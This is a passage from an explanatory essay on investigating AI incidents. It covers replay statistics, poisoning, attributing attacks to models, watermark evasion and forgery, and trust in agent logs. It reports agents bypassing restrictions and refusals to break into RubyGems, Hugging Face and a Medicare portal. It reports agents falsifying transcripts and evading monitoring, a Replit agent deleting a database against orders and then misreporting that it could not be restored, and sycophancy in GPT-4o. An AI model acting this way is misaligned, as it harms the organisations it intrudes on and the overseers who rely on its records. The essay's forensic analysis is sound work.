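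That last qualification matters because the search had gaps. Companies supplied information voluntarily, and some of it never came. Some companies had no central store of logs, and others didn't collect everything they should have. Investigators planned to inspect the grid operator and the control centres on site, but only to analyse data from the power plants. One of the unexplained disturbances that day, an unusual oscillation at 12:03, seemed to come from a single plant. The one-week window would also have missed an intruder who prepared months in advance, as Stuxnet's operators did, and left no trace in the final days.

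The electrical evidence was a more convincing argument against an attack than the absence of an intruder. Voltage had been swinging all morning, and the south had too few plants able to control it, partly because one had failed the evening before and the operator hadn't replaced it. As voltage rose, generators disconnected to avoid damage, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more generators. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that over 700 megawatts of solar plants around Badajoz dropped out at once, followed by nearly 1,000 more in five provinces within the next two seconds. The grid had also had high voltage and disconnections six days earlier, without collapsing. An attacker could have started such a chain reaction, but the known weaknesses were enough to produce it.

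Other investigators took longer to reach the same conclusion. By mid-May, the energy minister had told parliament that nothing indicated an attack on the grid operator, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Spain says no cyberattack on grid operator during blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a separate expert panel led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, whose networks the blackout had not affected, according to its *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The panel's first report, in October, left out the trigger, as Insurance Journal (2025) noted. The judge closed his inquiry in January 2026, according to Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026). El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025* quotes him as ruling out "absolutely" any indication of computer terrorism, which goes further than the committee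 did. ENTSO-E's final report (2026), published almost eleven months after the blackout, found many interacting factors and no single cause.

CrowdStrike needed only a day, while Spain needed months, largely because one company held nearly all the evidence in the CrowdStrike case. In Spain the committee had to send 770 requests for information to companies, many of which might have been partly at fault. These companies had reason to be careful, and in April 2026 the Spanish energy regulator announced proceedings that could lead to penalties (CNMC, 2026). The finding that there was no attack had not settled who should have kept the voltage down.

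An investigator's interests can bias the finding in either direction. Blaming an attack would have drawn attention away from how Red Eléctrica ran the grid, which makes the company's early denial of one more believable. Armed forces usually have the opposite incentive. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that critics have often accused states of too readily finding that harm to civilians in war was an accident.

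### The same software, two findings

The inquiries into Toyota's cars, which didn't involve an attacker, show how hard it can be to establish a software fault even with access to the code. In 2010, after complaints about cars that accelerated by themselves, the American road safety regulator asked NASA to examine Toyota's electronic throttle. NASA's engineers spent about ten months reading the source code and testing the cars, including by exposing them to electromagnetic interference. In 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic flaw able to open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous accidents, but added that this did not prove such a failure was impossible. The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, left out that caveat when he announced that there was no electronic cause.

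In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury reached a different conclusion about one car, a 2005 Camry that had sped off a highway exit in 2007, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, had spent well over a year examining Toyota's code with his team. He testified that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open. Some of the safeguards ran inside the same task and would stop with it. When engineers deliberately corrupted the bit in a running Camry, the throttle stayed open. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

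This conflict arose partly because NASA and the jury heard different accounts of the car's memory. Toyota had told NASA that the memory had protection against corrupted bits, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry had none. NASA was also looking for evidence that electronics had caused a whole class of accidents, while the jury had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not caused this one.

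Neither inquiry could show what had happened in Bookout's car. The fault Barr described would leave no record once someone switched the engine off, so he had to argue from the car's behaviour and the weakness of the other explanations. Toyota answered that she had pressed the wrong pedal, and that nobody had shown the fault occurring without an engineer causing it. The second point is fair, because corrupting a bit on purpose shows what the corruption does but not how often it happens on the road. But a fault that occurs once in many millions of trips would be nearly impossible to catch by waiting for it, and NASA's tests would very probably have missed it too.

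### What changes when the system is an AI model

Rare failures are a bigger problem with AI, because a language model can respond differently each time it receives the same input. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and usually picks one at random based on those probabilities. An investigator can switch off the random choice, but this may also remove the failure. Schneider and Breitinger point out that even with the random choice off, some hardware does not give exactly the same result twice.

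Replay can still help if investigators repeat it enough times. If a failure occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the hospital's software deletes the bookings once in every 1,000 runs. A hundred replays would then show no deletion 90% of the time, and a thousand would show none 37% of the time. Investigators would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

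If a fault occurs once in a thousand requests, a hundred clean replays give a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 to 1 against a fault, and 3,000 give 20 to 1. If the rate is one in a million, even 3,000 clean replays provide almost no evidence, although a hospital chain handling a million requests a day would lose its bookings about once a day. Failing to reproduce an event therefore doesn't rule out a fault unless investigators can say how often the event should have recurred.

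With the model itself and a reliable transcript, there is a quicker test. The investigator feeds in the recorded text and reads off the probability that the model gave to each word it is supposed to have written. A wildly improbable transcript suggests a different model, different settings or a forgery. (How far anyone can rely on transcripts is a problem of its own.)

A second difficulty is that the model may have changed since the incident. Replay can still work if someone kept the old version, its instructions, its tools and the material it read. The hospital can't keep the old version itself if the model runs on a developer's servers. The result can also depend on the state of other systems. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up orders, but gives generic advice when the database is too busy to answer. An investigator who replays the conversation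 when the database is less busy gets the right answer and may wrongly clear the system. The replay has to give the agent the same error message it received during the incident.

A trained model also usually has no equivalent of CrowdStrike's 21st field. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and nobody can point to the one that is wrong. Investigators can sometimes still find the cause by removing possible causes one at a time, but they have to work with larger parts, such as a document the model read, a tool, or the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives with every request). In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This looked like a malfunction, but xAI announced that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation. Running Grok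 with the old prompt could have shown that the change affected its behaviour, but investigators would have needed the company's editing records to find out who made it.

Removing one cause at a time works badly when causes combine. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the explanation wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery in combination. An investigator who tested each change separately might have found no fault in any of them. Testing every combination of ten changes takes 1,024 trials, each repeated many times because the outputs vary. Spain's engineers had a similar problem with voltage, but they could at least calculate how the parts of a grid affect one another.

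Replay helps least when someone has poisoned the training data, altering it so that the model learns a particular mistake. The mistake is then part of the model, so it will recur in replay, just as an accidental error would. In Schneider and Breitinger's drone attack, the culprit adds pictures of the victim to those of landing zones, but a badly trained drone might make the same mistake. The search for unauthorised access may also fail. If the developer gathers its pictures from the public web, a poisoner can post poisoned ones there without breaking into anything.

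Schneider and Breitinger suggest examining the training data for items that relate to the incident or have no innocent reason to be there, and testing whether the suspect model reacts more strongly than other models to things connected with the incident. A drone that confuses all sorts of people with landing zones probably had poor training. If it makes the mistake with one person and hardly anyone else, poisoning becomes much more likely, though a clever poisoner could include some strangers as cover.

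Investigators with the training data can also retrain the model without the suspicious pictures. Two models trained on identical data will differ somewhat, because training starts from random values and takes its examples in random order, so investigators need to train several models with the pictures and several without. This is cheap for a small vision system but may be too expensive for a large language model. If only the models trained on the pictures make the mistake, the pictures caused it. To learn whether someone intended the mistake, investigators have to find out who posted the pictures and why.

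## Can an attack be traced to a particular AI model and its developer?

The traces an intruder leaves may show only that some AI was involved, or they may also point to a family of models, an account with a developer, or a person. Investigators can be sure of one of these and know nothing about the others. In September 2026, outsiders linked three sets of intrusions to OpenAI's agents from the traces alone, and OpenAI hasn't disputed any of the links. The outsiders couldn't see what anyone at OpenAI had asked the agents to do.

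### A flood of packages

On 11 May 2026, large numbers of malicious packages began appearing on RubyGems, the public library of shared code for the Ruby programming language. The next day RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days. The security company Mend, in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, blamed a "malicious actor". Many of the packages contacted British government websites, and Mend took this consistency to mean that someone had planned the attack. Other security companies called it the GemStuffer campaign and couldn't work out its purpose, because the packages were collecting public information.

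The early accounts therefore described a hostile campaign by an unknown attacker, but not an ordinary criminal one, and Mend explicitly rejected the idea of opportunistic crime. Four months later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) made the link to AI, identifying GemStuffer as the work of OpenAI's agents. Earlier, in July, OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), a record in a public database of software weaknesses, had listed one of the packages named in that paper simply as malicious code.

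Mend's reasoning shows how an agent's behaviour can mislead someone who expects a human attacker. Thousands of packages with the same kind of target suggest a plan if people made them, but many copies of one model, given similar questions about British councils, would produce the same pattern without anyone planning an attack.

Timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the package names end in what appear to be timestamps, written as the number of seconds since 1970. Read this way, they span 33 seconds, from 02:23:50 to 02:24:23 UTC on 12 May, and each name contains the abbreviation of a different system for storing code. A person typing could hardly try five methods that quickly, but a short script could.

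Investigators need signs that the intruder understood what it read. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) set up decoy servers for hackers to attack and hid instructions in the text an intruder would see. An ordinary script ignores such instructions and a person is unlikely to obey them, but a language model may. They also measured how quickly the intruder answered, since a model takes a second or two and a person usually takes longer. In about three months, they recorded over eight million hacking attempts and found eight possible AI agents. The count is too old to show how common such agents are now, but the method still distinguishes an AI from a script, though it doesn't identify which AI was used.

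### The German wiki

Kitts and colleagues recognised the RubyGems packages partly because they had seen similar behaviour before. On 4 September, they and Cormac Slade Byrd had published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. It describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents on an almost abandoned German wiki for programmers. The agents' task was to look things up on the web, and they had permission to read but not to write. They found a way to write anyway and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

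The posts left little doubt that the writers were AI agents. One agent published a trick for getting past its network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that the trick worked. When an administrator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

The evidence that they were OpenAI's agents is more mixed. They gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose a name, and a model can be wrong about its own origin. DeepSeek's V3 model often claimed to be ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The best technical clue was that, within minutes of an edit, the same page was usually visited from IP addresses that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. That connects the edits to OpenAI's products,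 though an outside customer could have been using them.

Von Arx and colleagues considered this possibility and thought it unlikely. More than 3,700 differently named agents had run over six weeks, which would have been expensive for an outsider, and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of the hacking. They also found that 13 addresses registered to OpenAI visited the pages from 21 June, and that the agents stopped posting the next day. The visits are good evidence that OpenAI knew about the activity, but much weaker evidence that it was running the agents. If a customer had been misusing the models, OpenAI's staff might have looked at the same pages and closed the customer's account, and the posts would have stopped just as suddenly.

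OpenAI settled the question a day after publication by admitting that its agents had written to "several internet sites", according to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki. And A Hack That Went Undetected*. It had not disclosed anything about the wiki before, though OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* The visits suggest that some staff knew in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, complains that OpenAI left the wiki out of what METR and Redwood could investigate in August. OpenAI replied that it considered the episode a case of misalignment, like others it had described, and not a security breach that required urgent disclosure.

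### Recognising the same agents again

Kitts and colleagues had several reasons for connecting RubyGems with OpenAI. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as their author. Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, rated the packages it checked as 100% AI-generated. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that Pangram made almost no errors on longer passages of prose, but package code isn't prose. Even a correct rating wouldn't show which developer's model generated the packages.

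The packages also resembled the wiki posts. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the two sets of agents had accessed 49 of the same files, and that 1,397 packages mentioned a web-page conversion service that the wiki agents used heavily. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this resemblance more convincing than the names. He seems to be right, because anyone could have typed "oai" to embarrass OpenAI, but nobody could have copied the methods from the wiki posts, since the main flood of packages came almost two weeks before the agents' first successful post. However, the conversion service is open to everyone and the May packages mostly collected different files from those on the wiki, which weakens the argument.

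OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". It had told RubyGems nothing until then, according to people in the RubyGems community whom the researchers consulted. It is less clear how much of the flood of packages the confirmation covers. Mend had reported tens of thousands of packages, while Kitts and colleagues attribute a little over 2,000 to agents on the two main days. If both numbers are right, the source of most of the packages is still unknown.

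Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, was the first to notice that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Later in September he found that they had also been probing Hugging Face since at least 13 May, two months before the break-in. His evidence, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, was that agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to look for a way in. Nothing indicates that they found one.

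Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne checked his work and said the behaviour matched what OpenAI's agents were known to do "to a tee". Von Arx also checked it and agreed. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this in August, when it said its agents had stolen a Hugging Face user's credential to reach a file about biology. Its spokesman said the August disclosure covered the events of 13 May and that the company had privately notified Hugging Face about the new findings. The researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. They and OpenAI therefore disagree about how much the company had disclosed, but not about whose agents they were.

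Habits like these will probably be weaker evidence in future. In all three cases the activity came before anyone had published a description of it, so a forger had nothing to imitate. Now anyone who wants to frame OpenAI can read a list of several hundred package names. Some of the habits were also never very distinctive. Programmers have long put "zz" at the start of test files' names to push them to the bottom of a list, although Mowshowitz thinks the wiki explains the "zz" in names from other incidents, and there is a RubyGems package called "zz-oai-test12".

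### Fingerprints in text and code

A more systematic method is to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts by the model that wrote them. Models differ in the words they use most, their formatting and how they arrange an answer. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model for 97.1% of answers it hadn't seen, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the difference between models remained after another model rewrote or translated the text. Accuracy was only around 60% for telling apart four sizes of the same model.

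Models can be identified from the code they write about as accurately. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) tested this on C programs. It identified the right model 95.4% of the time among five leading models, and 97.6% of the time between two close relatives, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

These figures are of limited use in a real attack, because both studies fix the set of possible models in advance. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time among five models and its errors are spread evenly. If it names model A, that result is 76 times as likely if the attacker used A as if they used model B (0.95 to 0.0125). But suppose the attacker used a sixth model, made by training a copy of A on hacking manuals. The classifier can still only name one of its five models, and it will very likely name A. The likelihood ratio between A and the altered copy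 could then be close to 1. The finding "A or something derived from A" is much safer, but it doesn't identify a developer if A is free to download.

Another difference is that the studies used whole answers and whole programs, while an intruder leaves short commands, many of which would look the same whoever wrote them. Ransom notes and published posts are better material for tracing a model, if a person hasn't edited them.

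Identifying a model is easier if the investigator can question it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) uses questions that models answer in characteristic ways, and identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight exchanges. This method suits a public chatbot, but an agent carrying out an intrusion has no reason to answer the questions. A defender could try hiding them in a file that the agent is likely to read.

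### Is tracing infeasible in principle?

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) argues that the growing number of possible models makes it impossible, in general, to trace an attack to one of them. The argument starts from a 1967 theorem by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. In this argument, a model is the set of all texts it can produce. An investigator sees one text after another, until every text the model can produce has appeared, and names a suspect after each one. The investigator succeeds if at some point the guess is right and never changes again.

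Gold showed that identifying a model from its output can be impossible if there are infinitely many suspects. Suppose model 1 can write only "a", model 2 can write "a" and "aa", and so on, while one further model can write any number of a's. If an investigator has seen strings of up to 50 letters, model 50 fits, but so does the unlimited model. An investigator who always names the smallest model that fits will never stop changing the answer if the unlimited model is the culprit. Eventually settling on the unlimited model would be a mistake if the culprit was a limited model that can produce everything seen so far. More text doesn't help, because every finite sample fits both the unlimited model and some limited one.

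The theorem is correct, but investigations don't have to meet its standard. The number of models in the world is finite, and the paper acknowledges that models from a finite list can be identified if each is treated as a fixed set of possible texts. Investigators also don't need a guess that no future evidence could overturn, only evidence that one suspect is much more probable than another. That comparison depends on how often each model writes something, not only on whether it could. The classifiers work even though nearly every large model could in principle produce nearly every short text.

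The paper's practical argument is harder to dismiss. It estimates that the number of candidate models doubles about every six months, even if each open model gets only one round of further training. The obvious way to find the source is to feed the attack's text into every candidate and compare the probabilities. For a text of 1,000 word-pieces and a million models with 70 billion parameters each, this takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ calculations, which one high-end chip could do in roughly four days (loading a million models would take much longer). The missing prompt is perhaps a worse obstacle than computing power, because the probability of a text depends on the prompt, and trying all plausible prompts on all models is out of reach. Investigators also can't test a closed model this way, because only its developer can calculate its probabilities in full.

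PromptLayer's *Can AI Attacks Be Traced Back?* (2024), a summary of the paper, reports that tracing would remain slow and expensive even if a national system recorded every exchange with an AI. This seems too pessimistic, because investigators could search the record for a ransom note, as they would search an email archive, without first asking which model might have written it. The search would fail mainly when the attacker had rewritten the note or used a model outside the system.

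The paper therefore gives a good reason to distrust any claim to have identified one model among all models from a few lines of text. It has little bearing on cases like RubyGems, where the researchers had thousands of packages, names, dates and a comparison with known agents.

### Watermarks

A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new word, and the model leans towards green ones. Anyone with the key can count the green words. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, a text of T words without the watermark should contain about γT green ones. The detector calculates how far the actual count G is above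 that:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text should have about 100 green words. If it has 140, the z-score is 5.7, and a count that high would occur by chance in about one in a hundred million texts. This is much stronger evidence than a classifier's output, and it identifies whoever holds the key, normally the developer, but not the user.

Watermarks are unlikely to help much in tracing attacks. Code and commands leave a model little choice of words, and so little room for a watermark's pattern. An attacker can also have another model rephrase the text. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) trained small models to do this and evaded every watermark they tested, using less than seven hours of computing on a graphics chip (*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*).

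A forged watermark would be worse than a missing one, because it would make the wrong developer look almost certainly guilty. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that an attacker can query a model to learn its watermark's pattern for less than $50, then imitate or remove the watermark with an average success rate above 80%. The one-in-a-hundred-million figure is only the chance of an accidental match, so it doesn't account for forgery.

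### Accounts and usage logs

At best, these methods identify a model. To identify the person who used it, investigators usually need the records of the company that runs the model, showing who opened the account, how they paid, where they connected from and what they asked for. The usage log is the strongest evidence because it connects the text of an attack to a particular account at a particular time. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent against at least 17 organisations, and described how he chose what to steal and how much to demand. The victims would probably not have been able to work this out by comparing ransom notes.

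An account doesn't always identify the attacker, because criminals use stolen cards and other people's keys. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft described a group that had collected its customers' keys to an AI service from public sources and sold access to others, who made abusive images. The usage records pointed first to the customers, who were victims. Microsoft named four members of the group in February 2025, but it needed evidence from outside its logs and a court order to seize the group's website.

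Logs can also expire. When customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models, the company has usually kept their prompts and outputs for at most 30 days. If a victim discovers an intrusion two months after it happened, OpenAI may have already deleted those records by the time the victim learns which account to ask about.

If the attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer has no record of an account, payments or prompts. The attacker can switch off a watermark because he controls how the model picks its words, and he can delete any logs on his machine. Sometimes the model is still easy to identify, but this doesn't reveal who used it. *Nx Backdoored, AI-powered Ransomware, PhrackCTF*, an August 2025 issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, noted that the company ESET had found malware using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The malware's code named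 the model, but OpenAI could not tell who had made the malware. Its origin became known because researchers at New York University said they had built it as an experiment.

Investigators then have to rely on ordinary evidence, such as server rentals, payments and informants. A seized computer may still help, since they can compare the model file on it with published ones. An exact match shows which model was on the machine, but they need other evidence to build a case against its owner.

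### The Medicare portal

A developer can also have complete logs and take months to learn from them. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on health when it was refused access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way around the refusal and got in. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian government's systems didn't detect the intrusion. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

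OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August while reviewing older training and test runs because of the Hugging Face break-in. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles the press reports, says the notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

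Some of the delay occurred in Australia. Staff read the email on 11 September, but the agency responsible, Services Australia, didn't tell the country's cyber intelligence service until 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later. The extent of the damage was still unclear when the case became public on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned that the agent might have affected three other government websites, while BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* cites officials who said it had only read public information on those sites.

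OpenAI took about eight weeks to learn of the incident and almost four more to tell anyone in Canberra. Better logs might not have shortened the first delay, because OpenAI apparently already had the records and hadn't looked at them, and they would not have shortened the second. OpenAI may also have failed to check its records of the RubyGems attack. Willison wondered whether OpenAI had been unable to find that attack in its logs or had found it and kept quiet. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees learned of their agents' role only when outsiders published it. If they are right, OpenAI missed the attack even though hundreds of the packages had a version of its name on them.

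Investigators usually know of an intrusion before they look for the culprit, but in the Medicare case Services Australia learned of both from the same email. Without OpenAI's review, it might never have learned of either. Many other victims may be in this position. By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In November California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times in internal tests and had publicly reported only 27 of these cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). No court has yet tested these figures. The attorney general had demanded the underlying documents in September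 and, according to the complaint, received a 14-page letter about events that were already public.

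## How far can an AI system's own records be trusted?

OpenAI uncovered the Medicare intrusion by reviewing its old test runs, but it could find only what the records of those runs contained. Much of what investigators know about an agent comes from such records, and an agent can sometimes alter them or keep things out of them. Investigators can also ask the agent what it did, but its answers are even less reliable.

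### An agent's account of itself

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no changes. It deleted his live database anyway, then told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function, and it worked. AI Investigations, a guidance website for AI incident investigators, adds that the agent fabricated records and that nobody has published an investigation of the case.

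The agent's false claim about the backup could have been an attempt to cover up its mistake or an error about how the backup worked, and the claim alone doesn't show which. The agent's explanation for the deletion, which Lemkin posted online, was that it had panicked. This is weak evidence too, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything in its conversation, and panic is the sort of reason a person would give.

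AI Investigations advises investigators to treat an agent's statements as "artifacts, not testimony" and not to ask for its reasons in the first hours, because every question adds text to the session they are trying to preserve. Shutting the agent down immediately can destroy the session, so the site recommends revoking the agent's passwords first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and killing the program only as a last resort. An agent without passwords can usually do much less damage, and investigators can still copy its session.

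### What each record shows

Four records do most of the work in an investigation of an agent.

| Record | What it shows | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The instructions and material the agent received, the actions it took and the results it got back | Effects the agent never saw, and the work of programs it left running in the background |
| Chain of thought | The reasons the model wrote down before acting | Reasons it didn't write down |
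| Tool log | The commands a tool received, usually with the time and the account | Why the agent sent them, and anything it did by another route |
| Outside network log | Which machines exchanged data, when, and how much | The content, if the sender encrypted it, and who or what was using the machine |

Suppose the transcript of the hospital's agent shows it opening one list of patients and then stopping, but the internet provider's log shows 40 gigabytes leaving the building that night for an unknown address. Either something is missing from the transcript or another program sent the data, and the provider's log doesn't show which. The tool log may settle it if it contains a command the agent used to start a copying program an hour before the transfer.

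Even a complete transcript may not show what text the model received when it acted. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted much of the inbox of a director at Meta, although she had told it not to act. The usual explanation is that the session had grown too long, so the software replaced the earlier part with a summary that left out her instruction. AI Investigations points out that this is her own reconstruction and that nobody else has examined it. To check her explanation, an investigator would need both the full conversation and the shortened version the model received.

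### Keeping a record out of the agent's reach

A record is stronger evidence if the agent couldn't change it. Suppose a hospital's bookings go missing and its log shows no deletion. If the agent did delete them but couldn't edit the log, the chance of a clean log might be 1 in 100, allowing for a recording failure. If it could edit the log, the chance might be 30 in 100. (Both numbers are invented.) A clean log is almost certain if the agent deleted nothing, so it favours the agent's innocence by about 100 to 1 in the first case but only about 3 to 1 in the second. The agent's ability to edit the log weakens the evidence even if it never did so.

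Hugging Face recovered the attacking agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over. The agents could have altered those logs, so it was important that Hugging Face compared them with its own server records.

An organisation can also make later changes to a log visible with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same code. To link the entries of a log, the software calculates each entry's hash from its text and the hash before it:

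h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Here is a three-entry log, with invented and much shortened hashes:

| Entry | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:05 Agent opened the bookings | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:06 Agent deleted 4,000 bookings | b940 |
| 3 | 02:09 Agent closed the bookings | 52fa |

At 02:10 the hospital sends the last hash, 52fa, to an outside auditor. The next day someone changes "4,000" to "4" in the log. This changes the second hash to 1d83 and the third, which depends on it, to 0a6c. A forger who controls the log can recalculate every hash so that the log looks consistent, but its last hash is now 0a6c and the auditor's copy is 52fa. The auditor can tell from the mismatch that someone changed the log, but not what it said before.

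Hashing log entries doesn't help if an entry was false when it was first written. Suppose the agent deleted the bookings at 02:05, but the logging software relied on the agent's own report and recorded "Agent opened the bookings". The hashes would protect that false entry as well as a true one. They also can't reveal an action that was never logged. It's safer to have the database write the entry itself, on a server where the agent can't alter anything.

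Developers may not know about gaps in their monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. That seems right, since an intruder who controls those tools can affect every later investigation.

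### The METR and Redwood investigation

The most detailed outside study of an agent's records is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns the Hugging Face break-in. It describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, found in six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

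The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' full chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board the agents had set up in Artifactory, with over 70,000 messages and files. They traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them, and also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation.

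The findings changed considerably as the investigators got more data. On the first visit they started with about 80 selected transcripts, and the full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to cover roughly 30% of the agents' activity. They got a nearly complete set only on the third visit. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the cases they found were small tests. An investigation that ended after the two days originally planned would probably have missed the falsified entries.

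To check how complete their transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found the action for 93 messages, could identify only the agent for six, and couldn't trace the remaining one at all. They concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The first conclusion is slightly too confident for a sample of this size, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with nearly 5% of messages coming from agents outside the set.

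Some activity is missing because the agents' computing environments reset themselves, and some transcripts seem to end early. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from other clues. They tested their method against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI, but small errors in their chronology are still likely.

The agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by then they had administrator rights over the cluster of machines running it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents probably didn't change much, because the attempts they saw to delete messages had failed and the agents had little reason to keep trying. This is plausible, but it relies on how the agents usually behaved. Hourly copies on a separate system would have been better evidence.

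The investigators couldn't use the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it meant the investigators couldn't replay any part of the attack to see how often the behaviour recurred, or check whether the model would have been likely to write the text in its transcripts. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

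### An investigator that took part in the attack

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word-pieces long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model that made up the other 5% or so of the attackers. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they could check only parts of it.

The AI analysis contained mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. While preparing a chart, one analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the attackers' view of their own actions. When an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk called the AI analysis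 "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

These errors could make the agents look better or worse. The investigators suspected that their summaries were too charitable about deception and might also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The investigators saw no case of Sol lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed one. Repeating the searches with another developer's model would be a partial check, because that model is less likely to share Sol's habits.

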